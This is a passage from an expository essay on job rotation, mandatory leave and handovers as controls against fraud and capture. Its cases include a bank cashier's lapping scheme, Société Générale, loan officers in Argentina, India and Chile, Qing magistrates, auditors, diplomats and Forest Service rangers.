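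Short terms fit poorly with the timing of the notables' rise. District governors already had short terms around 1570, but notables did not hold most of the high provincial posts until about two centuries later. Terms became shorter in between, which could explain some of the delay. The life-term tax farms and the new levies could also explain some of it, since they came much closer to the notables' rise.

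Qing China also fits the theory poorly. Its magistrates served even shorter terms than Ottoman district governors did around 1570, yet local landowners did not generally take over as governors. The Qing court kept the rule of avoidance and did not sell lifetime rights to collect land tax. The comparison is rough, since a Qing county was not an Ottoman district, but it suggests that short terms alone do not turn rich families into provincial rulers.

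Rapid turnover may also have been a result of governors' declining importance. Abu-el-Haj suggested that the government tolerated it because, if tax farmers collected the money and notables raised the troops, it made little difference who held the title or for how long. Kunt's evidence cannot settle this, because the registers omit the reasons for dismissals.

War finance seems to explain more. The government needed cash and soldiers faster than its own officials could provide them, so it sold future revenue and paid local people to collect it. Yaycioglu places the decisive crisis after 1768, when war with Russia ended almost forty years of fair stability and left the treasury with costs it could not meet. The empire also lost Crimea and had to pay Russia compensation, according to Yaycioglu. Longer terms for governors would not have covered these wartime debts.

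The government's later attempt to do without notables also suggests that records and money mattered more than tenure. After 1839 it sent its own fiscal agents into the provinces, but Ursinus reports that they were extremely expensive. Central control improved only after the Ministry of Finance set up an agency mid-century to survey land, buildings and incomes. An official from elsewhere could then find out what a taxpayer owed without asking the local landowner.

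## How a successor uncovers what a predecessor hid

Ottoman headmen could deceive one governor after another because they all gave the same false number and all stayed in place. A secret kept by one person is easier to uncover. An employee who hides a theft often has to keep hiding it every day, and a colleague who takes over the work, even for two weeks, won't know what to conceal. This is why bank regulators press for mandatory leave.

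### The cashier who can't take a holiday

Imagine a small lender where one cashier receives customers' payments and enters them in the ledger. Each customer owes 1,000 a month, and one customer pays each working day. If a payment is five working days late, a computer mails the customer a reminder.

In a fraud accountants call lapping, a cashier keeps customer A's payment on Monday. A will eventually get a reminder for a bill he has already paid, so on Tuesday she enters B's payment under A's name. On Wednesday she uses C's money to cover B.

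| Day | Who pays | Whose account she credits | Who is short that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | Nobody's | A |
| Tuesday | B | A's | B |
| Wednesday | C | B's | C |
| Thursday | D | C's | D |
| Friday | E | D's | E |

The daily cash count doesn't reveal her theft, because the money in the drawer always matches the day's entries. No customer's account is short for more than a day, but until she puts back the 1,000, she has to move the shortfall to another customer's account every working day.

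Now suppose she goes on leave that weekend. On Monday her substitute receives F's payment and enters it under F's name, because he has no reason to do anything else. E's payment stays missing. By Friday it is five working days late, so the computer sends him a reminder, and the following Monday E arrives with his receipt. The ledger shows only one payment for the day he paid, and it is under D's name. D has a receipt for the day before, when the ledger shows a payment from C. The substitute can follow the receipts back to A, who has one for a day when the ledger shows no payment.

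If she had taken only one week off, she would have been back at her desk when E came in. She could have apologised for a clerical error and entered that day's money under his name.

The scheme can also hide at most four days' takings. If she steals a second 1,000, two customers are short at any time and each waits two days for credit. With five payments missing, each customer would wait five days and the reminders would start. The limit is 4,000 here but would be 200,000 at a branch that receives 50,000 a day.

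Many frauds need no upkeep. A manager who takes a bribe to approve a loan has nothing more to do, and the loan may not fail for years. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) nevertheless states that "most frauds or embezzlements require the continual presence of the wrongdoer." It gives no figures, and the claim is hard to check. Frauds that need daily attention come to light when the perpetrator falls ill, so supervisors probably see more of them than of frauds that don't.

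### When an absence exposes a fraud

An absence has to outlast the slowest item the employee has left unresolved. In the cashier's case, E comes in on the sixth working day of her leave, so five days off would expose nothing. Ten days off would give the substitute four more days after that to follow the receipts.

If the absence is long enough, three more things have to happen. Someone else has to do the work instead of leaving it in a pile. The absent employee has to be unable to do it from home or through a colleague. And the substitute has to notice the problem and report it. If *w*, *a* and *s* are the probabilities of these, each worked out on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of detection is

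*P* = *w* × *a* × *s*

Suppose that a substitute really takes over 90% of the time, that the bank then keeps the absentee out 80% of the time, and that the substitute notices and reports half of what he could. The chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. Perfecting both the takeover and the lockout would raise it only to 50%, while raising reporting alone to 90% would bring it to about 65%.

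Annual leave gives the bank a new chance to catch a fraud each year. At 36% a year, the chance of catching it within three years is about 74% if the yearly chances are independent, but often they aren't. If the same friend covers for the cashier every summer and kept quiet the first time, that friend will probably keep quiet again.

Reporting is probably the weakest step. The substitute may take the gap for a mistake, or he may be junior to the person he is filling in for. He may also expect her to fill in for him next month.

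### What bank regulators ask for

The reasoning is older than the Federal Reserve's guidance. California DFPI's *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985) answers a question about the state banking regulator's policy that bank employees take two consecutive weeks of vacation a year. The regulator wrote that no statute required this, but that it considered the policy sound practice, told examiners to list violations and could take action over them. It warned that the benefit might disappear entirely if nobody took over the absent employee's duties.

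The Federal Reserve issued guidance in December 1996, after what it described as significant trading losses caused by illegal activities. It asked banks to identify their sensitive positions, especially in trading and wire transfers, and to keep the people in them away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. Banks could do this through leave, temporary reassignment, or both. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve removed references to reputational risk from the guidance but kept the two-week minimum.

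The FDIC's version is in *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its manual for bank examiners dated March 2015. India's central bank set out its current rules in its November 2025 directions to commercial banks (Reserve Bank of India, 2025).

| | Federal Reserve | FDIC | Reserve Bank of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be absent | Staff in sensitive positions | All officers and employees | Staff in sensitive positions |
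| Shortest absence | Two consecutive weeks, and long enough for pending transactions to clear | Two consecutive weeks | Ten working days in one spell, every year |
| Warning to the employee | No rule | No rule for leave, but no advance notice of rotations | None |
| Remote access | Banks must cut it, and colleagues may not carry out the absentee's instructions | Banks should consider suspending it, and at least monitor it | None, except to company email |
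| Substitute | Essential | Most or all of the benefit is lost without one | No explicit rule |

The Indian rule has the advantage of surprise. With a month's notice, the cashier could borrow 1,000, credit E before she left, and start again when she returned. According to Lele's *Send bank staff in sensitive operations on leave without intimation*, the people affected include staff in treasury operations and currency chests, where banks store notes. Banks must therefore fill difficult jobs suddenly, with substitutes who have had no briefing. The lack of a briefing may be useful, since the absent employee would have written it and could have left out anything they wanted to hide.

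The exception for email is a weakness because an absent manager can still tell a subordinate which entry to make, and the Federal Reserve wants banks to stop such messages. The Indian directions also don't require anyone else to do the absent employee's work, although a bank could hardly leave most sensitive posts idle for ten days.

India's rules are stricter about people who avoid leave. Internal auditors must report every breach, whatever the excuse, and must examine all the transactions of staff who were not rotated or did not take their leave. An employee who says she is too busy to take leave may be honest, but she is also behaving as the cashier would. American supervisors rely more on discretion. The Federal Reserve lets managers grant waivers if they document them and tell the internal auditors. If a bank falls short of two weeks, the FDIC tells examiners to discuss the benefits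 of the control with its managers and directors, and to encourage them to review and approve the bank's actual policy and any exceptions every year. A bank with no two-week policy should set up and strictly enforce compensating controls.

The FDIC also describes separation of duties, which would have stopped the cashier at the outset. One person should not control a transaction from beginning to end, so whoever receives payments would not also keep the ledger. Because a small branch may not have enough staff for this, and two people can still collude, the FDIC recommends leave and rotation as well.

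### Société Générale

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on trades made by Jérôme Kerviel, a share derivatives trader. Press accounts at the time described him as reluctant to take leave, and his case is now commonly cited in support of mandatory leave. The bank's own inquiry suggests that two weeks away might not have been enough to expose his trades.

According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, the bank found that some of his fictitious deals had a deferred start date. The other party to such a deal has little reason to confirm or pay anything until it begins, so a trader who can choose that date can also choose how long the deal stays pending. A bank that followed the Federal Reserve's guidance literally would have had to keep him away until those deals came due, possibly for much longer than two weeks.

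Kerviel also had answers for people who asked questions. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the inspectors' summary report, records that he used forged emails on seven occasions. The inspectors concluded that support and control staff had generally followed their procedures but had not systematically checked further than the rules required, and had not identified the fraud before 18 January 2008.

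The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers conducted a second inquiry and blamed a "mismatch" between the staff available for support and control and the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, a news article from the time.

In the formula, *s* was low. The control staff saw the evidence repeatedly and accepted the explanations they were given. A trader who took over Kerviel's positions would have had a stronger motive to press for an answer, because he would have had to account for their profits and losses himself. This is a reason to give the work to someone who becomes responsible for the results, rather than someone who only runs through a checklist.

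### Loan officers who expect a successor

Expecting a successor can lead people to report bad news before they leave. The best evidence is in *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010). The figures below are from an earlier version, published in 2008.

"Information and Incentives Inside the Firm" studied the Argentine operations of a large multinational bank, in a division that lent to small and medium-sized firms. Each firm had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and gave the firm a risk rating every month. Officers used their own judgement for ratings from 1, the safest, to 3. Firms in default received a 4 or a 5.

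An officer who had recommended a loan therefore also decided whether to report that it was going wrong. The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years. The chance that a firm's officer would change was below 5% a month for the first two and a half years. Of the officer-firm relationships that reached the 34th month, 58% ended within the next three months. Because the rotation date depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, the researchers could separate the effect of approaching rotation from changes in the firm's own health.

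The researchers compared each officer's ratings with the ratings that other banks gave the same firms at the same time. During the first two years, officers became more optimistic than the other banks and their ratings became less useful. By the end of the second year, a firm rated 2 was no more likely to default in the next 12 months than a firm rated 1, after controlling for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, officers had begun to downgrade firms in trouble, and a firm rated 2 was 28 percentage points more likely to default than a firm rated 1.

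The bank used the better information. In the year before a likely change of officer, a typical downgrade led it to cut lending to the firm by 5.2% to 8.5%. Its average lending still rose by an estimated 41% relative to what the same firms borrowed elsewhere, presumably because it could now tell which firms were sound.

Several checks support the idea that the prospect of a successor caused the change. Officers who ended up keeping their firms had reported in the same way as those who lost them. A computer rating based only on accounts, payment history and collateral showed no such pattern, and neither did other banks' ratings. The officers' reports became less informative for two years and then more informative, whereas they would have improved steadily if the officers had only been learning about the firms.

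### Why confessing costs less

The bank did not pay officers for accurate ratings, but it did form opinions of the officers. The researchers had no data on pay, so they used the size of an officer's portfolio to measure her standing. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year lost about 15% of the firms she managed. If her successor made the downgrade instead, the original officer lost two to four times as much according to one part of the working paper, and four to five times as much according to another. The successor's own career did not suffer if she reported the problem within her first six months.

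Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which the bank judges two skills, making good loans and spotting bad ones. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, half of all officers are good. A good officer's loans are sound 80% of the time, and she spots 75% of the unsound ones. For a bad officer, the figures are 20% and 25%.

If an officer reports that her loan is unsound, the bank becomes less confident that she is a good officer. A good officer makes an unsound loan and spots the problem with probability 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15, and a bad one does so with probability 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. The bank's belief that she is good therefore falls from 50% to 0.15/0.35, or 43%, so she is better off keeping quiet if nobody ever replaces her.

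Suppose a successor will take over, and the bank can't yet tell whether she is good. She has an even chance of spotting the unsound loan, and if she does, she will report it because she didn't make it.

| What happens | Bank's belief that the first officer is good |
|---|---|
| She reports the unsound loan | 43% |
| She hides it and the successor finds it | 8% |
| She hides it and the successor misses it | 62% |

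The belief falls to 8% because the officer now seems to have failed at both skills. She made an unsound loan and apparently didn't notice. Hiding the problem gives her an average of 35%, so she does better to confess.

Differences between officers fit this account. The oldest quarter, whose reputations with the bank were presumably long established, did not change their ratings as rotation approached. The optimism was stronger among officers who had expanded lending to a firm the most, and so bore more responsibility for the loans.

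The size of the penalty for exposure is less certain than its existence. Successors downgraded firms only about a tenth as often as outgoing officers did, so the estimate depends on few cases. The loans that officers left for a successor to find may also have been worse than those they disclosed, in which case part of the extra penalty was for the bad loan rather than for hiding it. The evidence also comes from one bank, which may have chosen its rule to suit its business.

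None of this requires a bribe, unlike the bargains in the laboratory experiments. If officers had been colluding with borrowers, a mid-relationship downgrade would have signaled honesty and should have helped an officer's career, but it harmed her. Rotation worked by giving the bank a second officer's assessment of the borrower.

Because officers knew the rotation date in advance, they could put off reporting bad news, since a firm in trouble might recover before anyone else looked at it. The bank therefore lent on inflated ratings for much of each relationship. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing the date at random and moving only some of the officers, since the threat alone had changed what they reported. Rotation also needs evidence that a third party can check. *Costs of Job Rotation* argues that when an officer's information is mostly judgement, the bank can't tell whether to blame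 her or her successor, and rotation may then make lending worse.

### Handing over a Qing county

In the Argentine bank, a new officer could report bad news for several months without being blamed for it. An incoming magistrate under the Qing dynasty had much less leeway. As historians usually describe the rule, he checked the county's treasury, granary and tax accounts against his predecessor's books, and became personally liable for any shortfall in the accounts he accepted.

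A new magistrate had good reason to check the accounts before he signed, since he had no part in the old losses and a missed shortfall could ruin him. His predecessor knew this, and so had a reason to keep the accounts in order. Magistrates moved so often that a county went through such an inspection every few years.

Refusing the accounts could also hurt the new magistrate's career. The governor, who would decide his next post, might have recommended the predecessor or shared in the proceeds. Suppose the shortfall is 1,000 taels of silver, and offending the governor would be as bad for the new magistrate as losing 300. If he accepts the accounts, he has to make up the shortfall only if his own successor refuses them. He therefore does better to accept if he thinks the chance of that is below 30%.

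His choice then depends on what he expects from his own successor, who will face the same choice. Nobody dares accept a shortfall if everybody expects honest inspections, but signing is safe if everybody expects successors to sign. In that case the gap passes from magistrate to magistrate, as the cashier's passed from customer to customer, and each one who accepts it also has a reason to hide it.

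Two features of county government made signing more likely. Official funds did not cover the cost of running a county, so a newcomer could not easily tell theft from routine but unauthorized spending, and he could expect to leave a shortfall of his own. The same clerks kept both the old books and the new ones, so they could show him where the money had gone or help both men produce accounts that balanced.

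Making a successor liable for problems he inherits is most useful if the liability begins after a short period in which he can report them freely, and if he reports to somebody with no stake in his predecessor's reputation. A Chinese magistrate usually had no such person to report to, because his report went up through the provincial officials who had supervised his predecessor.

### Changing auditors

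Company auditors can also have a reason to protect accounts they have already approved. Pressure for rotation grew after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was indicted in 2002 for destroying documents from the audit. Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed that year, made audit firms change the lead partner on a public company's audit every five years. Hertzberg and colleagues list France, Germany and Italy among the other countries that require partner rotation. The European Union later required listed companies to change the whole audit firm, normally after ten years.

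Changing only the audit partner preserves more knowledge than changing the firm, since the rest of the team and its files stay. But the new partner works for the same firm as the old one. Announcing that last year's accounts were wrong exposes his colleagues to lawsuits and may lose the firm a client. Unlike the Argentine bank, which wanted to hear bad news about its loans, an audit firm may prefer not to hear bad news about its audits. A new firm has no such loyalty and may be glad to expose a rival's mistakes. But it knows least about the client in its first year, when it depends heavily on what the client's staff choose to explain.

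The evidence on whether rotation improves audits is mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), compulsory rotation made the people playing auditors less willing to issue reports biased towards their clients. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that real companies with longer-serving auditors tended to have less extreme accounting adjustments, which suggests that experience helped auditors restrain managers.

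Both results may be right, because the experiment isolated the temptation to please a client and left out most of what a real auditor has to learn. In the company data, long tenure may have been partly a result of good accounts. Before rotation became compulsory, companies and auditors could part whenever they liked, and a company with clean accounts had less reason to look for a new auditor.

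## What is lost with each move

A new audit firm can read last year's accounts, but it doesn't have the previous auditor's sense of which managers exaggerate. Economists call the accounts hard information, meaning facts that a third party can check. The auditor's sense of the managers is soft information, meaning judgement and local knowledge that are difficult to write down or verify.

Two Indian farmers who have never missed a loan payment might have identical repayment records, the hard information. But one has relatives who would help her in a bad year, while the other is thinking of giving up farming. A loan officer who knows the village will lend to the first and hesitate to lend to the second. This example is adapted from *Costs of Job Rotation*, a study of farm lending by Subhendu Bhowal, Krishnamurthy Subramanian and Prasanna Tantri.

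When that officer moves on, her successor gets the complete repayment records. She can also leave a note that the second farmer seems restless. But her successor can't tell whether she wrote it after ten visits or after hearing a rumour, and it may be out of date by the time he needs it. A farmer who confided in her may not confide in him.

### Two or three years in a capital

Diplomats rely largely on soft information, but foreign ministries move them often. American diplomats usually spend two or three years in a post and British diplomats about three or four, with shorter tours in dangerous places. One reason is the fear of clientitis, a diplomat's tendency to take the host country's side.

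Language skill is the easiest loss to measure. The State Department's language school allows about 88 weeks to bring an English speaker to a professional level in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. An officer who learns Chinese for a single three-year posting therefore spends more than a third of the combined training and posting time in class. The US Foreign Service Act of 1980, quoted in Sawyer's article on the State Department's language tests, calls for staff with "a useful knowledge" of the local language.

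Officers who did not meet the language requirement filled 23% of the State Department's overseas positions that had one in September 2016, according to GAO's *Department of State* (2017). The share was 37% in the Near East, 34% in Africa and 31% in South and Central Asia. Officers told GAO that these gaps had sometimes affected visa decisions and their ability to address security concerns.

That was an improvement of eight percentage points on 2008, but the department's own evaluation in December 2018 found limited progress in filling such positions with qualified people. The percentage may also make the department's performance look better than it is. Officials and diplomats suggested to GAO that staffing and cost influenced which positions carried a requirement, and positions without one can't count as shortfalls.

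Britain instead publishes the number of language exam passes held by Foreign Office staff. Parallel Parliament's *Russia* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer that staff held almost 100 valid passes in Russian at an advanced level or above, and almost 75 in Mandarin. Passes expire after five years and the count leaves out native speakers without a pass, so it can't show how many posts lack a speaker.

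### One-year tours in Afghanistan

During the war in Afghanistan, American civilians and soldiers commonly served for a year or less. In *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a review of two decades of reconstruction, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction concluded that every agency had suffered "annual lobotomies" as staff left and their successors started from scratch and made similar mistakes.

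If Americans on one-year tours in Afghanistan took even three months to find out who mattered in a province, they spent a quarter of the tour learning. Afghan officials who stayed would have known better than each new American what the last one had promised. The tours were short because the work was dangerous and kept people from their families, and fear of capture had little to do with it, but each person still took their knowledge with them when they left.

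### When the ambassador leaves

Contacts are harder to count than languages, so researchers look at how rotation affects relations between countries. In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021), the political scientist Matt Malis used the roughly three-year cycle on which the United States replaces its ambassadors. These scheduled departures aren't caused by worsening relations, so they allow a fairly clean comparison. Malis found that turnover raised the risk of a militarised dispute, a threat or use of force between the two states, and reduced American exports.

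His result combines the loss of an experienced person with any vacancy that follows, and a ministry could avoid the vacancy by having a successor ready. Militarised disputes are rare, so I trust the direction of his estimate more than its size.

Vacancies also seem to do damage. In Hindustan Times' *U.S. Ambassadors Are Missing in Action Under Trump*, Tom Shannon, the US ambassador to Brazil from 2010 to 2013, said that the foreign minister or the president would see him whenever he called. "That would not be true for a chargé d'affaires," he said, meaning the lower-ranking diplomat who runs an embassy without an ambassador. A stand-in may know the country well and still lack access, because access comes partly with the title.

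The United States now has many stand-ins for ambassadors, with 93 of 196 ambassadorships vacant on 27 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). In a survey for *Trust is Gone* (2026), a report by the American diplomats' union, AFSA, 65% of respondents said that changes since January 2025 had harmed relationships with foreign counterparts. Only 1,061 of 6,400 members replied, and the State Department called them disgruntled. The changes included mass layoffs and shifting policy, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary rotation.

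### The case for area specialists

A ministry could reduce some of these losses by keeping people in one region. An officer who serves in Cairo, Amman and Riyadh learns Arabic once and uses it for nine years, which cuts the share of her time she spends in class from over a third to about a sixth. She also arrives at her third post knowing who has quarrelled with whom.

GAO reported in 2006 that some officers believed too much time in one region would hurt their chances of promotion, which may have discouraged them from seeking posts where they could use their languages again. At the time, 60% of the staff in language positions in Sana'a, Yemen, did not meet the language requirement. The problem was still a concern in 2026, when The Foreign Service Journal listed a legal provision on "promoting reutilization of language skills".

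The case against specialists is that officials can grow sympathetic to a region as well as to a post. Officers in the Indian Administrative Service who moved within one state kept their ties to its politicians, and a diplomat who spends her career in the Arab world may come to see every dispute from that region's point of view. In the 1970s, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger introduced the Global Outlook Program, which diplomats called GLOP, to move them out of the regions they knew.

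Officials at headquarters who dislike the news can mistake expertise for sympathy. In the 1940s several American specialists on China reported that the Nationalist government was losing to the Communists. Critics later accused them of favouring the Communists, and the State Department forced some of them out in the 1950s, after the Nationalists had lost. A minister who treats unwelcome reports as a symptom of clientitis risks removing the people most likely to be right.

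Moving officers between rivals within a region makes the choice less stark. Someone who goes from Delhi to Islamabad can still use most of the everyday spoken language and has to listen to the other side.

### Farm loans in India

Banks offer better measurements of the value of soft information than embassies do. *Costs of Job Rotation* used records from a large, partly state-owned Indian bank. The records cover 43,771 crop loans that 44 officers made between October 2005 and May 2012 at 14 randomly chosen rural branches in three states.

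The manager of each branch was its only loan officer and met every borrower in person. The farmers had less than two hectares of land, kept no financial records, paid no income tax and had no savings account at the bank. The officer had almost nothing to go on except repayment records on earlier loans and her own judgement. Every loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, so she could not spot trouble early from missed monthly instalments.

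The bank moved officers after about three years, in practice after 33 to 39 months, so an officer could tell which loans would fall due under her successor. A loan made in her tenth month would fall due before she left, but one made in her thirty-fourth almost certainly would not.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that visiting a farmer takes a loan officer 1 unit of effort and raises the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points, and that the credit for a repaid loan is worth 8 units of effort to her. If she will still be there when the loan falls due, the expected benefit to her is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so she makes the visit. If the loan will pass to her successor and the bank splits the credit evenly between them, the expected benefit is only 0.8, so she doesn't.

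Her successor makes the same calculation when he decides whether to visit the farmer during the season. If the loan fails, he can say that she chose badly, and she can say that he neglected a good customer. The bank has no way to tell who is right. It could give both of them full credit for every repaid loan, but its annual appraisals counted loan performance only when the bank could attribute it to the employee.

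The records fit this reasoning. Loans that an officer made from her 27th month onward were more likely to default than her earlier ones, and the gap widened as her departure approached.

| Loans compared | Extra chance of default (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Made in the last six months of an expected three-year tenure, against earlier loans | 10 |
| Made in the last three months | 18 |
| Made in the last month | 22 |
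| Handled by two officers, against loans handled by one | 42–48 |

These are very large effects, though default here means only that the farmer missed the due date. On average, 63% of the loans were late, and 27% stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as non-performing. The bank could rarely seize land because local politicians protected farmers, so repayment depended unusually heavily on the officer's choice of borrower and her persistence. A lender better able to enforce repayment would probably lose less from the same policy.

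The researchers looked for other explanations. A new officer might not have known the village, or might have stopped a predecessor's practice of issuing fresh loans to disguise old ones that had gone bad. Neither would explain the defaults that occurred when the bank was late in moving an officer. An officer who made a loan in her 26th month expected a successor to collect it, but if she stayed until her 39th month she collected it herself. Such loans still defaulted about 15 percentage points more often than loans she had always expected to collect, apparently because she had taken less care in choosing the borrower.

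The evidence that successors also slackened is weaker. Among the loans that changed hands, those that spent longer under the new officer did worse. But the old officer had also made those loans closest to her departure, perhaps with the least care, so the researchers could not separate the two officers' effects.

Officers remained careful about what a successor could check, and near the end of their tenure they lent less often to farmers with a previous default on record. Under nearly the same three-year rule, the same fear of exposure had made the Argentine loan officers more candid, but the firms they lent to had accounts and made payments along the way. In India, a successor could check only one line in a file, and rotation made the lending worse.

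Rotation also hurt farmers who had done nothing wrong. Borrowers whose loans passed to a new officer waited about a month longer for their next loan than other borrowers did. The new officer presumably suspected that his predecessor had chosen borrowers carelessly, and he could not tell which of them were good choices.

### When a loan officer in Chile is away

A loan officer who plans to leave can neglect her work before she goes. Illness is not planned, so clients' behaviour while their officer is out sick shows how much the relationship itself matters. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, which lent to them with in effect no collateral. An earlier draft, Drexler and Schoar (2011), *Does Soft Information Matters?*, describes officers who spent about half of each day visiting clients. One client asked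 his officer whether to add a second storey to his business.

When the officer was away, a client's chance of getting a new loan fell by about a fifth. Clients in good standing became about 22% more likely to fall behind on payments, relative to the average rate. Only 11% of the clients whom a replacement turned down got a loan elsewhere.

The size of the loss depended on why the officer had gone.

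| Reason for absence | Chance to brief the replacement | New loans | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | Usually none | Down about 20%, mainly because fewer clients applied | More late payments |
| Maternity leave | Months of notice | A similar fall, again mainly in applications | More late payments and defaults |
| Resignation | A few weeks, and a reputation to protect | No fall | More clients a month late, but no more defaults |
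| Dismissal | Little reason to help | The largest fall | More late payments and defaults |

An officer's illness gives the cleanest comparison because neither the officer nor the bank chose the timing. Small borrowers and those with low credit scores lost the most access to credit, while large borrowers and those with high scores lost almost none. This is what one would expect if the officer had been using private knowledge in place of documents.

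Advance notice of maternity leave helped because officers seem to have arranged loans for clients before they left, which accounts for part of the later fall in applications. They may have judged it easier to lend early than to explain each client to a colleague.

Resignations did the least harm. Drexler and Schoar explain this by the small job market for loan officers in Chile, where an officer who leaves a mess behind or takes clients along soon gets a bad reputation. But most of these officers left because another employer wanted them, so their clients may also have been better than average. Dismissed officers had often made bad loans. Defaults among their clients were already rising in the month before they left, and the sharp fall in new lending afterwards was probably good for the bank, so it should not be counted as a cost of turnover.

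A bank that rotates people on schedule can copy the better conditions in this table by giving advance notice and holding departing officers accountable for how their clients do afterwards. Notice is less useful in the Indian case, because officers used the known date to decide which loans to neglect.

### Projects that outlast their managers

International organisations rotate staff for much the same reasons as foreign ministries, including the fear that someone will "go native". Heinzel and Tobin found in *Managing Turnover* that 45 of the 54 main international organisations working in development refer publicly to rotation or mobility policies. World Bank staff should stay in an assignment for at least three years and look for another by the fifth year. After seven years, managers help to move them.

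Many development projects run longer than that. At the World Bank, a task team leader oversees each project from design to completion, deals with the borrowing government and writes the progress reviews. Heinzel and Tobin cite two earlier studies, of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, that associated changes of team leader with weaker project results. In their own earlier work, they linked unexpected departures to worse procurement and more complaints to the Inspection Panel, which hears from people who say a World Bank project has harmed them.

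These are associations, and the causation could run the other way. A team leader whose project is failing has good reason to look for another job, and her manager may replace her because of it. Her successor would then take over a project that was already failing.

Heinzel and Tobin plan to avoid this problem by asking thousands of World Bank staff to judge invented projects. Each person will read four descriptions in which six features vary independently, such as whether the leader left unexpectedly and whether the handover went badly. A troubled project can't cause a departure, because the researchers decide who leaves. But the answers will measure what staff believe about turnover, and people who have been through a bad handover may overstate its effects.

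They expect less to be lost when the successor has worked in similar countries. If they are right, the World Bank has the same reason as a foreign ministry to move people within a region.

### How long a posting should last

Each move reduces output, and each extra year in post adds to the risk of capture. If the output lost in each move equals *K* years of a post-holder's normal output, and each posting lasts *T* years, the average annual loss is *K*/*T* of normal output.

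Suppose that the yearly harm from capture starts at zero and grows by *h* for each year in post. It reaches *hT* by the end, so it averages *hT*/2. The average yearly cost is then

*K*/*T* + *hT*/2

A longer posting shrinks the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where one more day in post saves exactly as much on moving as it adds in harm, which is where *K*/*T*² = *h*/2, or

*T* = √(2*K*/*h*)

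If each move loses half a year's output and the harm grows by a tenth of a year's output annually, then *T* is √10, or about 3.2 years. Neither figure comes from data, and the loss at other lengths matters more than the exact answer.

| Years in post | Cost of moving, per year | Harm from capture, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
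| 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Overall losses are nearly the same for postings of two to five years, so a ministry's choice between three years and four matters little. Losses are much higher for one-year and ten-year postings. The best posting length grows with the square root of *K*, so *K* has to quadruple before that length doubles.

The formula can also show what an employer would have to believe for its rule to make sense. Suppose an American nuclear inspector works at half her full value while she learns a plant, which takes one to two years. Then *K* is between 0.5 and 1, and a ten-year tour is the best choice only if the yearly harm from capture grows each year by 1 to 2% of a year's output. The move from seven years to ten fits a doubling of *K*, and trouble filling the posts is a plausible reason for *K* to rise. With *K* at 0.5, the one-year tours of Americans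 in Kabul would be the best choice only if capture wiped out a person's whole output by the end of the first year, which nobody believed.

Very short postings are worse than the table suggests. Some harm is present from the start of a posting, because family ties and dependence on local informants are both strongest on arrival. A governor who expects to leave soon may also take more.

*K* also varies by job. If a bank's loans run for a year, each move hands over a year's worth of loans however long the officer stayed, so *K* should include the cost of neglecting those loans. A successor who can check the records may uncover enough to offset much of the cost of the move. Officials can therefore rotate often in posts that rely mainly on hard information, but should stay longer where the work depends on judgement. Unfortunately, those are also the posts where a principal has the most trouble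 noticing capture.

An average also hides rare disasters. If a captured inspector overlooks a fault that later destroys a reactor, the loss exceeds any plausible saving on moving costs, so an employer who fears such an event should choose a shorter posting than the formula gives.

A move resets the harm to its starting level only if the ties belonged to the person who left. In a Qing county, much of the harm came through the clerks, who stayed, so the state incurred another *K* with each new magistrate while most of *h* remained.

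## Transfers that build loyalty to the organisation

The formula includes the output lost in a move and the local ties it cuts, but not how moving changes the official. An official who changes town every three years leaves behind her neighbours, her doctor and her children's school, but keeps the same employer. After several moves, the employer may be the only thing that the places she has lived have in common, and her colleagues may be the only people whose opinion of her still matters after the next move.

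The best-known account of transfers building loyalty to an organisation is about the US Forest Service. The agency took charge of 60 million acres of remote western land in 1905 and now manages 191 million.

### Kaufman's five rangers

In the 1950s a ranger ran each district of a national forest. He fought fires, supervised logging and limited how many animals a rancher could graze. He worked far from his superiors, among the people who gained or lost from his decisions. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman, in *The Forest Ranger* (1960), studied five rangers in different parts of the country to find out why the Forest Service had nevertheless held together.

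*Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a summary of Kaufman's book by the podcast Talking About Organizations, lists the forces he thought could divide the rangers. Communication with headquarters was difficult, firms that wanted the forest's resources were always nearby, and the rangers had their own preferences. A ranger might also "go native". The Forest Service used several methods to counter this.

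| Device | How it limited a ranger |
|---|---|
| Manual and directives | Settled many decisions before a case arose |
| Work diaries and reports | Showed superiors how he spent his time |
| Inspections | Let officials compare his reports with the forest |
| Appeals by the public | Brought disputed decisions to his superiors' attention |
| Frequent transfers | Broke local ties and widened his experience |
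| Recruitment from one profession | Brought in men with similar training and opinions |
| Promotion from within | Made his career depend on other Forest Service officers |

Kaufman discussed transfers in his chapter on detecting and discouraging deviation, alongside diaries and inspections. When a ranger moved, his successor took over his records and his forest and could compare the two.

Apple (1997), in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests*, reports Kaufman's observation that the transfers also made the Forest Service the main influence in a ranger's life and the only source of continuity when everything else kept changing.

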